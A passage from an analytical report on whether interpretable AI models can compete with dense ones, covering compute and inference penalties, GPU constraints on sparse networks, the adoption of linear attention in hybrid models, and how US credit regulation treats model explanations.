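If m stays the same, the interpretable model stays a fixed number of months behind, because both kinds of model improve at the same rate. This is what Guide Labs means when it describes the penalty as a small, fixed offset. If the penalty grows, the delay gets longer every year.

This could happen, for example, if improvements developed for dense networks don't work in interpretable ones. In the middle case, if the interpretable project gets the fivefold growth in compute but none of the threefold growth in efficiency, its penalty triples every year and its delay grows by log 3 / log 15, or about five months a year. If researchers instead halve a 100-fold penalty every year, it disappears in under seven years. Much of the case for a temporary push rests on this second possibility, since a push would pay people to find improvements that shrink the penalty.

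The penalty could also grow with the size of the model. If the interpretable model's loss falls with an exponent of 0.056 and the dense model's with 0.060, the penalty rises by about 18% for every tenfold increase in the dense model's compute. Over a millionfold increase, roughly the step from Guide Labs' small runs to a frontier model, it grows by a factor of 2.7. Guide Labs could easily have missed a difference of 0.004 in its experiments, because it is no larger than the margin of error on one of the company's exponents.

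Measurements on tiny models overstate the compute that larger models lose to a concept layer, because the loss is greatest in the smallest models. They may understate the compute lost by avoiding superposition, because a larger model has more concepts to keep apart. Most results on the other designs also suggest that small models understate the loss. Softmax linear units hurt larger models more until the rescaling step let some superposition back in. In the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, and the error fell more slowly as the autoencoders grew. The estimate for weight-sparse networks comes only from small models, so it is weak evidence of what a model of commercial size would need.

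A constant penalty is therefore plausible for a layer added to the end of an ordinary transformer, but optimistic for a network that has to be interpretable throughout.

### The cost of every answer

Developers train a model once, but running it to answer questions, called inference, takes compute every time someone uses it. An interpretable model can need more compute for inference because it does extra work for each token, as Steerling does, or because it needs more weights to match a dense model's loss.

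The second penalty is the extra compute needed to run the model. When developers have more training compute, the best plan is to enlarge both the model and its training data. In Guide Labs' fit for ordinary left-to-right models, the best number of weights grows as compute to the power of 0.53, close to a square root. A training penalty of 10 therefore implies a model about 3.4 times as large, which needs about 3.4 times as much compute for each answer. Weight-sparse networks do worse than this rule implies, because their estimated penalty is as high for running as for training.

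Suppose a developer spends $300 million on training a dense model and $600 million on running it. An interpretable model with a training penalty of 5 would cost $1.5 billion to train and, at 2.3 times the size, about $1.4 billion to run. If the model were used ten times as much, the extra training cost would still be $1.2 billion, but the extra running cost would rise from $0.8 billion to about $8 billion. Because the extra training cost doesn't grow with use, a funder can cover it with a single grant.

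Inference costs also affect how capable a model is in use, since models often do better when they reason for longer. On a fixed budget per question, a model that costs ten times as much per token can produce only a tenth as much reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the job. If a dense model costs one cent per answer, a 100-fold compute penalty raises the price to a dollar. A bank could easily afford that for each mortgage application, but a company that answers a billion questions a day would pay an extra $990 million a day.

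## Do chips and software shut out sparse and modular networks?

The cost of getting an answer from an AI model depends on the chip as well as on the amount of arithmetic, because AI chips do some kinds of arithmetic many times faster than others. An interpretable network that suits the chip badly will cost more to run than one that suits it well, even if both need the same number of operations. Better chips or software might therefore remove part of the extra cost.

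### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this problem its name. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the algorithms by 1989, but the field took decades more to accept that deep networks were promising. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which ordinary processors do slowly. In the 2000s researchers turned to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games and films that do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

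Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suit hand-written rules but make neural networks awkward to build.

Hooker argues that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. She concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so supporters of almost any failed idea can blame the chips. To judge whether chips are to blame in the case of readable networks, we need to know what slows those networks down.

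### Why GPUs favour full blocks of numbers

Gao and colleagues explain the problem for their weight-sparse networks in an appendix. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, has special matrix units that do about 989 trillion operations per second. Everything else on the chip manages about 60 trillion. A kernel, which is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, reaches the higher speed by working on tiles, or rectangular blocks of neighbouring numbers:

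1. It copies a tile from the main memory to a small, fast memory on the chip.
2. The matrix units multiply the whole tile at once, while the next one loads.
3. It writes the results back to the main memory.

In a weight-sparse network, training leaves the nonzero weights scattered irregularly. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a 128-by-256 block has about 33 nonzero weights out of 32,768. The matrix units can't skip the zeros, so nearly all of their work is wasted.

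The chip's general-purpose cores can handle the nonzero weights one at a time. Based on the speeds of the cores and the matrix units, the cores should be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they are faster only below about 1%, presumably because looking up scattered numbers also takes time. If the time needed is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, a network with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero would run about ten times faster on the cores than on the matrix units. That would reduce a 100- to 1,000-fold penalty to one that is still 10- to 100-fold.

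The matrix units do support one kind of sparsity, the "2:4" pattern, in which at least two weights in every group of four are zero. The chip stores only two values for each group, with a short code for their positions, and does half the multiplications, so the gain is at most twofold however sparse the network is. With 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, about 99.6% of the groups contain only zeros, but the chip still processes two slots for each. When the OpenAI researchers tried this pattern, the gain was generally less than twofold.

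### Why training gains less than running

Training a layer takes three large matrix multiplications. The first computes the layer's output from its input, and the second passes error information back to earlier layers. Both multiply sparse weights by dense matrices, so a sparse kernel could speed them up. The third computes how much each weight should change, and it multiplies two dense matrices.

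The third multiplication must include the weights that are currently zero, because training may replace a nonzero weight with one of them, as in the earlier example with four weights. In ordinary training the three multiplications need about the same amount of arithmetic, so even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast.

The optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight, also keeps running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but this made training noticeably worse.

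They consider these training problems tractable. For example, a program might estimate which weights will be largest, or spread the search for them over many steps. They have already sped up the selection of the largest numbers, which their method does at every step. The standard software library does this slowly, by sorting, so they wrote a much faster version that searches for the right cut-off value.

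But they did not rewrite the rest of their software to use sparse kernels, because this would have made it harder to try new ideas quickly. That was a sensible choice for a research team, and it shows how the lottery works day to day, since each group that takes the dense route to save time does nothing to make the sparse route faster.

### What sparse kernels have achieved

Hooker predicted in 2020 that the next few generations of chips or kernels would support scattered zeros. She considered this a safe bet because companies wanted to shrink existing models by removing weights. Progress has been slower than she predicted.

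Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, report that when about half the weights are zero, none of the earlier sparse kernels beat a dense one on modern GPUs. Their own kernel first fits as many weights as it can into the 2:4 pattern, which allows two nonzero weights in each group of four. It then moves the surplus from crowded groups, about 18% of the nonzero weights, into empty slots in other groups and records where they belong. The general-purpose cores handle the last 1% or so. Lu and colleagues say theirs is the first kernel to beat dense multiplication on GPUs with the fast memory now used in AI chips. It helps when a model is writing its answer but is slower than a dense kernel when the model is reading the prompt.

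Companies aim to remove about half of a model's weights because, without retraining, language models deteriorate quickly beyond that. Lu and colleagues report the perplexity of Llama 7B, an open model, after one method had removed some of its weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. It rose from 5.5 for the full model to 6.9 with half the weights removed, 10.4 with 60% removed and 68.8 with 70% removed. OpenAI's readable networks have about 99.9% of their weights at zero, so kernels that companies develop for their own models are unlikely to help those networks much.

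*Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, an October 2026 preprint, found that a layer with 5% of its weights nonzero was prohibitively slow when those weights were scattered. Grouping them into small square blocks helped, but only with custom kernels. The block-sparse code in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, was no faster than the dense version. The obstacle in this case was the software, since a better kernel on the same chip removed it.

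### Sparse activations

MoE-X and Sparse Transformer use another kind of sparsity, in which few neurons are active. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) presents kernels for this kind. The researchers, from the start-up Sakana AI and NVIDIA, wanted to make models more efficient, not more readable. A mild penalty on activity during training left fewer than 1% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks active for a typical token, and the kernels skip the idle ones. A few tokens still activate several hundred neurons, so the training kernel uses an ordinary dense calculation for those tokens.

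| Size of model | Average test score, dense and sparse | Gain in running speed | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 40.4% and 40.4% | 17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% and 44.7% | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% and 46.2% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% and 48.8% | 20.5% | 21.9% |

The gains grow with size, and the models lose almost no ability, but the gains are small compared with the amount of work the kernels skip. A third of the work in these feed-forward blocks goes to finding which neurons are active, and the rest of the transformer still has to run. Even so, judging by the blocks' share of the weights, a perfect kernel would make the model nearly twice as fast, while the real one made it about a fifth faster.

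The result is still encouraging for this group of readable designs. Even without special kernels, a network with few active neurons runs as fast on an ordinary GPU as a dense network of the same size. With them, it could have somewhat more neurons without running slower, which is how MoE-X and Sparse Transformer try to recover lost performance.

### Chips that can skip zeros

Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer, with about 900,000 small cores that each have their own memory. Data doesn't have to travel from a separate memory in large tiles, and each core can process a single number when it arrives, so the chip can skip zeros.

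In *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment*, Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues (2024) report that training speed on Cerebras's chip closely matched the theoretical ideal, which is about 3.3 times the dense speed when 70% of the weights are zero. They demonstrated this on a single large matrix multiplication. They also found that removing 70% of the weights from Llama 2 7B at once cut its average test score from 42.1 to about 14. The score fell only to 38.7 when they removed half of the weights, trained the model on 45 billion tokens, removed more weights until 70% were zero, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. Cerebras and Neural Magic, a company that made software for sparse models, did this work together, so both had a product to promote.

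An independent test found more mixed results. Shah, Di and Becchi (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3*, wrote their own kernels and compared the chip with an ordinary processor, not a GPU. The chip was up to 100 times faster when 90% of the numbers were zero, but beyond 99% its advantage shrank until it was about as fast as the processor, or slower. They attribute this to the time it took to send data to and from the chip. A language model whose weights stayed on the chip might avoid much of this delay, but the result still gives reason to doubt that networks with 99.9% zeros would run much faster on it.

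Shah and colleagues also note that developers using Cerebras's PyTorch interface have to store the whole matrix, zeros included, and a map of where the zeros are. OpenAI's method relies on very wide networks whose weights are nearly all zero, so on this chip they would take up as much memory as dense networks of the same size unless someone wrote low-level code for them.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, reports that OpenAI agreed in January to buy computing capacity from Cerebras in a deal worth over $10 billion. The purpose is to produce long answers quickly, and the survey does not mention sparse networks as a reason. Researchers who build sparse networks may still benefit from a chip that other people pay for, as deep-learning researchers once benefited from chips made for video games.

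### What investment can't change

Gao and colleagues argue that weight-sparse networks would be at a permanent disadvantage to dense ones, even on a chip designed for them. If the chip moves weights in tiles, it mostly moves zeros. If it moves them individually, it needs wiring that can take any number from memory to any arithmetic unit. That wiring takes up area that a dense design would use for more arithmetic, so a sparse chip of the same size does fewer multiplications per second.

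This seems right, but it concerns only the speed of the arithmetic, not how much of it a network needs. Suppose a sparse chip does a fifth as many multiplications per second as a dense chip of the same size. A sparse network would still run faster on it than a dense network on the dense chip if it needed less than a fifth as many multiplications to perform equally well. The area argument therefore shows that sparse chips do arithmetic more slowly, but not that sparse networks take longer to run.

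No one has published how much area the wiring takes. The only peak speed Cerebras has published, 125 thousand trillion operations per second, is for sparse calculations, so outsiders can't compare it with a dense speed for the same chip.

A sparse network that gives up superposition may also need more nonzero weights than a dense network of equal ability, which would add to the computation wasted on multiplying zeros. Gao and colleagues do not say how much of their sparse models' extra computation comes from multiplying zeros, how much from their training method and how much from giving up superposition. Better kernels and chips would reduce only the part that comes from multiplying zeros.

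When Hooker wrote, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and she says that chipmakers need a use for it that will last more than three years. Readable sparse networks are not yet such a use. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on how language models have changed research, recommends that researchers write algorithms and software for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, to create a market for them. This would win over chipmakers slowly, but writing software is far cheaper than making a chip.

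### Why mixtures of experts fit

A mixture of experts also leaves most of its weights unused for any one token, but it skips them in whole blocks. The chip multiplies the chosen experts' dense matrices in the usual tiles and doesn't fetch the other experts' weights, so developers could adopt the design without waiting for new chips.

This advantage may weaken as experts get smaller. Separate experts with only a few neurons each would have matrices smaller than the tiles that GPUs handle best, so they would start to have the same problems as scattered weights. Designers who want very narrow experts may have to write custom kernels.

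Gao and colleagues are interested in combining the two designs by giving each expert sparse weights. Only part of the network would run at a time, which might let it have more nonzero weights without returning to superposition. But each expert would still need scattered multiplications.

The hardware barrier therefore differs a great deal between the readable designs:

| Design | What the chip has to do | Hardware barrier |
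|---|---|---|
| Scorecards and additive models | Look up and add a few numbers | None |
| Steerling's concept layer | Multiply dense matrices and pick the strongest concepts | Small |
| GRAM, REX and FlexOlmo | Run or skip whole dense blocks | Small |
| MoE-X and Sparse Transformer | Multiply dense matrices, ideally skipping idle neurons | Small, but savings need special kernels |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Multiply scattered single weights | Large, and part of it may be permanent |

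Chips are a weak explanation for any shortfall in most readable designs. If a concept layer or a modular network performs worse than an opaque model, the reason is probably the design, the data or a lack of experience. The chip explanation is strongest for weight-sparse networks, which are also the ones people can follow in the most detail.

Steerling may have a separate problem because it is a diffusion model, not because of its concept layer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as an example of an approach that might be better in the long run but that researchers could neglect because it lacks efficient hardware.

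## Is near-equal performance enough to displace the transformer?

Since at least 2023, the transformer has had rivals that performed nearly as well in small tests. Their designers wanted to process long texts more efficiently, not to make networks interpretable, but the rivals' record still helps show whether near-equal performance makes developers switch. At first it did not. Developers have since used the rival designs in several of the largest open models, but only to replace some of a transformer's layers.

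### Why long texts are expensive

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. That is about 500,000 for a letter of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens of computer code. While a model writes, it also stores data about every earlier token in fast memory, and this "KV cache" grows with the text. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), the report on the model Ring-Linear-2.0, gives these computation and memory demands as the reason to replace some attention layers with "linear" ones.

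Each token has a query (what it is looking for), a key (the label by which later tokens find it) and a value (the information it passes on). All three are lists of numbers. An ordinary attention layer scores the match between the current query and every earlier key, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the earlier values in those proportions. Linear attention, in its simplest form, skips the conversion into shares. The output for token t is then

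yₜ = Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · qₜ)

This is only multiplication and addition, so the layer can add up the earlier tokens before it knows the query:

yₜ = Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The term vₜkₜᵀ is a grid that holds every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. For each token, the layer adds this grid to a running total, S, and can then discard the token. The work per token therefore stays the same however long the text is. As *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) points out, such a layer is a kind of recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size.

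The memory can be very small. In Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it is a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary layer that stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token would fill the same space after 64 tokens.

Mamba, the best-known rival, is a state-space model and works in a similar way. Before it adds a new token, it multiplies the old memory by a decay factor between 0 and 1. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that this factor depends on the input, so the model can retain a name while letting filler words fade. RWKV (2023) and xLSTM (2024) also carry a fixed-size memory from token to token.

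### What a fixed-size memory loses

Suppose keys have only two numbers, and a layer has stored the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 2 under the key (0, 1). Its memory is (5, 2), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. If the layer now stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the memory becomes (11, 10) and the same query returns 11. An ordinary attention layer would still have all three entries and could look up the first. Newer linear designs subtract whatever the memory already returns for a key before they write to it. Here the query would then return about 8.2, which is closer to 5 but still wrong. As in superposition, the error arises because the layer has stored more entries (three) than it has dimensions (two).

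Such errors hardly affect the usual measure of performance. *Mamba* (December 2023) claimed that its architecture had the modelling power of a transformer, and that a version with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) later trained 72 small models, with six kinds of linear attention and five ratios of linear to full-attention layers, and measured general text prediction and recall separately. The models predicted text about equally well at every ratio, but those with more full-attention layers recalled specific facts from the text much better, especially when there were fewer than three linear layers for each full one.

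A developer who looked only at loss would therefore have seen equal performance and missed the weakness. In 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon Mamba, which has no attention layers. But its Falcon-H1 models of 2025 combine Mamba layers with attention, as do IBM's Granite 4.0 models from the same year.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax built large models that mixed linear and full attention, including M1, which systems-analysis.ru dates to June 2025. Its next model, M2, released that October, used full attention in every layer. Explaining the decision, MiniMax (2025) says that the hybrid matched full attention on standard benchmarks and in small trials, but was clearly worse at a larger scale on questions that require linking several facts.

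MiniMax wrote new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it matched again. The company still did not trust the result, because nobody knew whether those tests would predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses existed. Checking would have taken a lot of compute, which the design was supposed to save. MiniMax had also run into serious rounding problems during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

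Software was another obstacle, as Hooker's hardware lottery would predict. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs leave the chip waiting for data from memory. The software for reusing work between conversations was also built for an ordinary cache.

For M2, MiniMax tested another shortcut, sliding-window attention, in which some layers see only the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the scores after pretraining:

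| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with help from the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The first three rows show parity and the last two show a large loss. After further training, the windowed version had mixed results on tasks under 32,000 tokens, doing better on some, but it was significantly worse on longer tasks. The experiment disadvantaged the windowed design because the engineers converted a model that had already begun training with full attention. MiniMax found that the model's ways of retrieving information formed early and that later training could hardly change them. These scores are therefore better evidence against switching to windows partway through training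 than against using them from the start, and they do not measure linear attention.

In its post about M2, MiniMax predicted that the benefits of more efficient attention would emerge as texts grew longer. Many readers nevertheless took M2 as proof that such attention had failed. tscholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, correctly replied that MiniMax had not said so, though he had a stake in the question because his team was building hybrids.

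By June 2026 MiniMax had dropped full attention again, this time for sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a lightweight first step that scores the whole text and picks the most relevant blocks, followed by ordinary attention to those blocks alone. The model can still look up exact earlier tokens, unlike a model that relies on a fixed-size memory. SemiAnalysis relays MiniMax's report that a test model with 109 billion weights had quality on par with ordinary attention and used 28.4 times less attention compute at a million tokens. According to its model card, the finished model, M3, writes 15 times faster than M2 at that length.

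### How linear attention got into the largest open models

In the same week as MiniMax's post, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) presented Moonshot's own hybrid in *Kimi Linear* and claimed it was the first to outperform full attention in a fair comparison. They trained the hybrid and a full-attention version with an identical recipe. The hybrid has 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active for any token, and uses three linear layers for every full-attention layer. On one exam-style test it scored 51.0, against 47.2 for full attention. According to reading notes by jianyuh (2025), the 3:1 ratio gave a better balance of speed and loss than 1:1 or 7:1.

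Three in four of the hybrid's layers no longer need a growing cache, so the cache shrinks by up to 75%. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, the hybrid takes 1.84 milliseconds to produce each token, compared with 11.48 for an ordinary design.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, also mixes the two kinds of layer. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* post reports that the model generates text 3.5 times faster than an earlier Qwen model with 235 billion weights when the text is 32,000 tokens long, and 7.2 times faster at 256,000 tokens. Linear attention doesn't account for all of this speedup, because the new model also uses fewer active weights and predicts several tokens at once. But those changes should help at any length, so the doubling of the speedup between the two lengths probably comes mostly from the attention layers.

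Moonshot then scaled up its hybrid to build Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. According to codepointer, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57.1 at launch, compared with 59.9 for the leading closed model and 51.1 for the next open one. *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, but this figure combines the effects of several changes, so it doesn't show how much linear attention contributed.

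| Model | Date | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | Linear and full |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Full only |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | Three linear to one full |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Three linear to one full |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | Sparse |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 linear, 24 full |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 34 linear, 11 sparse |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 linear, 24 sparse |

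NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super is also a hybrid, which dimensionstp's *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰* describes as a mix of Mamba and transformer layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that the 24 remaining attention layers in K3.1 Pro select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token, so no layer attends to the whole text any more. By late 2026, it is therefore wrong to say that linear attention has failed, although the idea of a large language model with no attention at all has.

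The developers themselves measured nearly all of these gains, but companies have also acted on them. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* traces the linear layers and roughly 3:1 pattern of Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash to Kimi Linear, which comes from Z.ai's competitor Moonshot.

### Components and full replacements

The winning designs changed one part of the transformer and kept the rest. Kimi K3 still has feed-forward experts, a router and dense matrices that suit existing chips. Developers could therefore keep most of their methods and retain some attention layers to make up for the new layers' weak recall. Even this partial change required new software. Kimi (2026) reports that the new layers caused problems for the usual way of reusing cached text, so Moonshot wrote a solution and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Moonshot had already published the code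 for the layers. It had a commercial reason to do this work, which its competitors could also use.

Among the readable designs, Steerling's concept layer is the closest to a component of this kind, because it sits at the end of an ordinary transformer. REX goes further because it works on a finished model. Weight-sparse networks are full replacements, since they change every matrix and need different kernels, and this record contains no evidence that developers would adopt one for being nearly as good.

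The comparison is limited because linear attention and concept layers offer different benefits. Linear attention cut the computation needed to process long texts severalfold, and developers still waited until they believed that quality had not suffered. A concept layer adds computation to make the model legible. None of the adopters above had to decide whether to accept extra computation for a property that doesn't make a model faster or more capable, so their choices can't show what a bank or a safety team would do. They do suggest that equal scores on standard tests won't be enough for a general-purpose developer, especially if the scores come from small models, as they do for most of the readable networks.

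Replacing only some of the layers also works less well for legibility than for speed. Most of the compute savings are available when three-quarters of the layers use less compute, but when the same share is readable, the opaque quarter may still determine the output, just as information in a side channel can bypass a concept bottleneck. A readable component therefore has to sit where the computation must pass through it, which is also where any weakness in it reduces performance most.

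The record also leaves out many of the most capable models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full descriptions of their designs. These companies may already use hybrids, or may have tried and rejected them.

Of the interpretable designs, the Prototype Transformer most resembles the successful rivals, because it also reduces the computation needed to process long texts. That might have been enough to attract developers in 2023. Now the design would have to compete with linear and sparse attention, which already offer the same kind of reduction in models with hundreds of billions of weights or more.

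## Can regulated sectors sustain interpretable AI until it competes?

Developers of general-purpose models have adopted new designs mainly for speed or quality, so they have little reason to invest in interpretability. Banks, insurers and hospitals might have a reason, because they answer to regulators. If their purchases funded the development of interpretable models for long enough, the models might improve until other buyers wanted them too.

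### How a protected niche works

Schot and Geels, who study how technologies spread, point out that new technologies are at first badly suited to the uses they will eventually serve, so they can't compete immediately, and many never get from the laboratory to the market. *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, 1998) proposed a remedy called strategic niche management. Governments or companies create a protected space where people use the technology and learn from it, and then remove the protection in a controlled way.

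Solar cells developed in such niches. The satellite Vanguard 1 carried some in 1958, because a satellite has few other ways to get power for years, whatever the price. In the 1970s they powered remote telephone relays and warning lights on oil platforms, and Germany and other countries later paid generous rates for solar power. Manufacturers learned to make cells more cheaply in each market, and solar is now among the cheapest new sources of electricity in much of the world.

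The programming language Ada remained niche. The US Department of Defense commissioned it for reliable military software and for years required contractors to use it. Most other programmers learned C and C++, which offered more tools and jobs. The department dropped the requirement in 1997, and Ada is now used mainly in aircraft, trains and other systems where a failure could kill people.

Solar cells for satellites and for roofs are similar enough that progress on one helped the other. The programming language Ada, by contrast, got better at the checks that aircraft makers need, which gave web companies no reason to switch to it. Interpretable AI could follow either pattern. A regulated market protects it only if opaque models can't satisfy the rules, and tips research towards it only if what people learn there also improves interpretable language models.

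### What a refused borrower must hear

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give people the reasons for refusing them credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires the notice to state the principal reasons and accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

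It describes two ways to pick the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. The example below uses the applicant from the earlier additive model, with invented averages. Higher numbers mean more risk.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
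| Share of credit-card limit in use | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Recent credit inquiries | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Average age of accounts | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The main reason is card use, followed by recent inquiries. The lender could list only "share of credit limit in use" on the notice, without stating that 60% was too high or what share would have been acceptable. The additive model could supply both facts, but the lender gets no legal benefit from including them.

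Boosted trees have no such column of contributions, so a lender needs a post-hoc method to produce one. A popular method, SHAP, adds the applicant's features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. The commentary permits any method that gives results substantially similar to the two it describes, so a post-hoc explanation is acceptable if it identifies the right factors. If it identifies the wrong ones, the lender has broken the rule, but the applicant cannot tell.

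The CFPB used to put more pressure on opaque models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders could not use a model if it was too complicated for them to give specific reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check them. In a second circular, the CFPB (2024) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons was the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation still requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but the federal statement that most directly questioned post-hoc explanations is no longer in effect.

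Another reason to prefer a readable model has weakened. A lender that can see every term in its model can more easily find the ones that disadvantage a minority group. But since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has no longer included the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for such a disadvantage without intending it (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). State laws still allow these claims. Massachusetts, for example, reached a settlement with a student lender partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

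Scorecards are still the standard in consumer credit, but the duty to give reasons has not kept out more complicated models, which some credit-card companies already use.

### Bank supervisors and the readable part of the system

Banks also have to manage the risk that a model is wrong. On 17 April 2026 the American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on managing this risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that they also cancelled a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

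The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk, which slightly favours simple models. But for models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank can follow that advice while using a black-box model, provided it tests the model well.

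The guidance also doesn't cover generative AI, simple arithmetic, or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. In the lender's system described earlier, this excludes the two language models, the calculator and the rule engine, leaving only the scorecard, which is already the easiest statistical model to check. Banks should still control the other parts under their own policies, and the supervisors plan to ask for information about generative AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. For now, the guidance gives banks no reason to buy a readable language model.

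### Whether regulators should insist on simple models

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that forcing lenders to use simple models usually makes both the lender and the regulator worse off. They compare such a ban on complexity with a rule that allows any model but restricts a simple description of it:

1. The lender builds a model as complicated as it likes.
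2. The regulator summarises the model's scores with a linear regression on a few variables, five in the main test.
3. The lender may only use a model whose five coefficients match values the regulator has chosen.

In one case, the regulator wanted the model to treat past late payments less harshly. The rule cut the coefficient on the share of accounts ever paid late from 0.256 to 0.143. As a result, a share ten percentage points higher raised the predicted default rate by 1.1 points less than before.

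Let R be the score the regulator would ideally use and L the lender's preferred score. When the two differ over how to score people, the flexible rule is better for the regulator if

(error in a simple description of L − R) < (error in a simple version of R)

The complicated model's disagreement with the regulator's score must be easier to describe than credit risk as a whole. Suppose a five-variable description of the disagreement has an error of 2, while a five-variable replacement for the regulator's score has an error of 10. The regulator should then allow the complicated model but limit how complex the description can be. Banning complicated models makes sense when the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or when simple models lose very little accuracy.

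Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complicated models were boosted trees with 518 variables, and the simple ones were linear regressions with five. Lenders approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. An unregulated lender using boosted trees approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority ones. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator restricted the five variables that best summarised the credit score, and to about zero when it restricted the five most closely related to minority status. The simple model predicted repayment considerably worse and reduced the gap by only 1.0 point.

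This is a strong argument against limiting lenders to five variables, but a much weaker one against Rudin's proposal, because a five-variable linear regression is one of the crudest readable models. An additive model can use many more variables and fit a curve to each, and on the large TabArena credit table such models almost tied with the best opaque ones. If the same held for these 518 variables, the right-hand side of the inequality would be close to zero and a ban on opaque models would do little harm. Rudin and Blattner's group therefore disagree mostly about how much accuracy a good readable model loses, which someone could measure by adding an additive model to the same test.

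A regulator's summary also reveals less than a readable model would. A summary with five coefficients can show that a lender treats two groups similarly on average, but not why it refused a particular person.

### Insurance and medical devices

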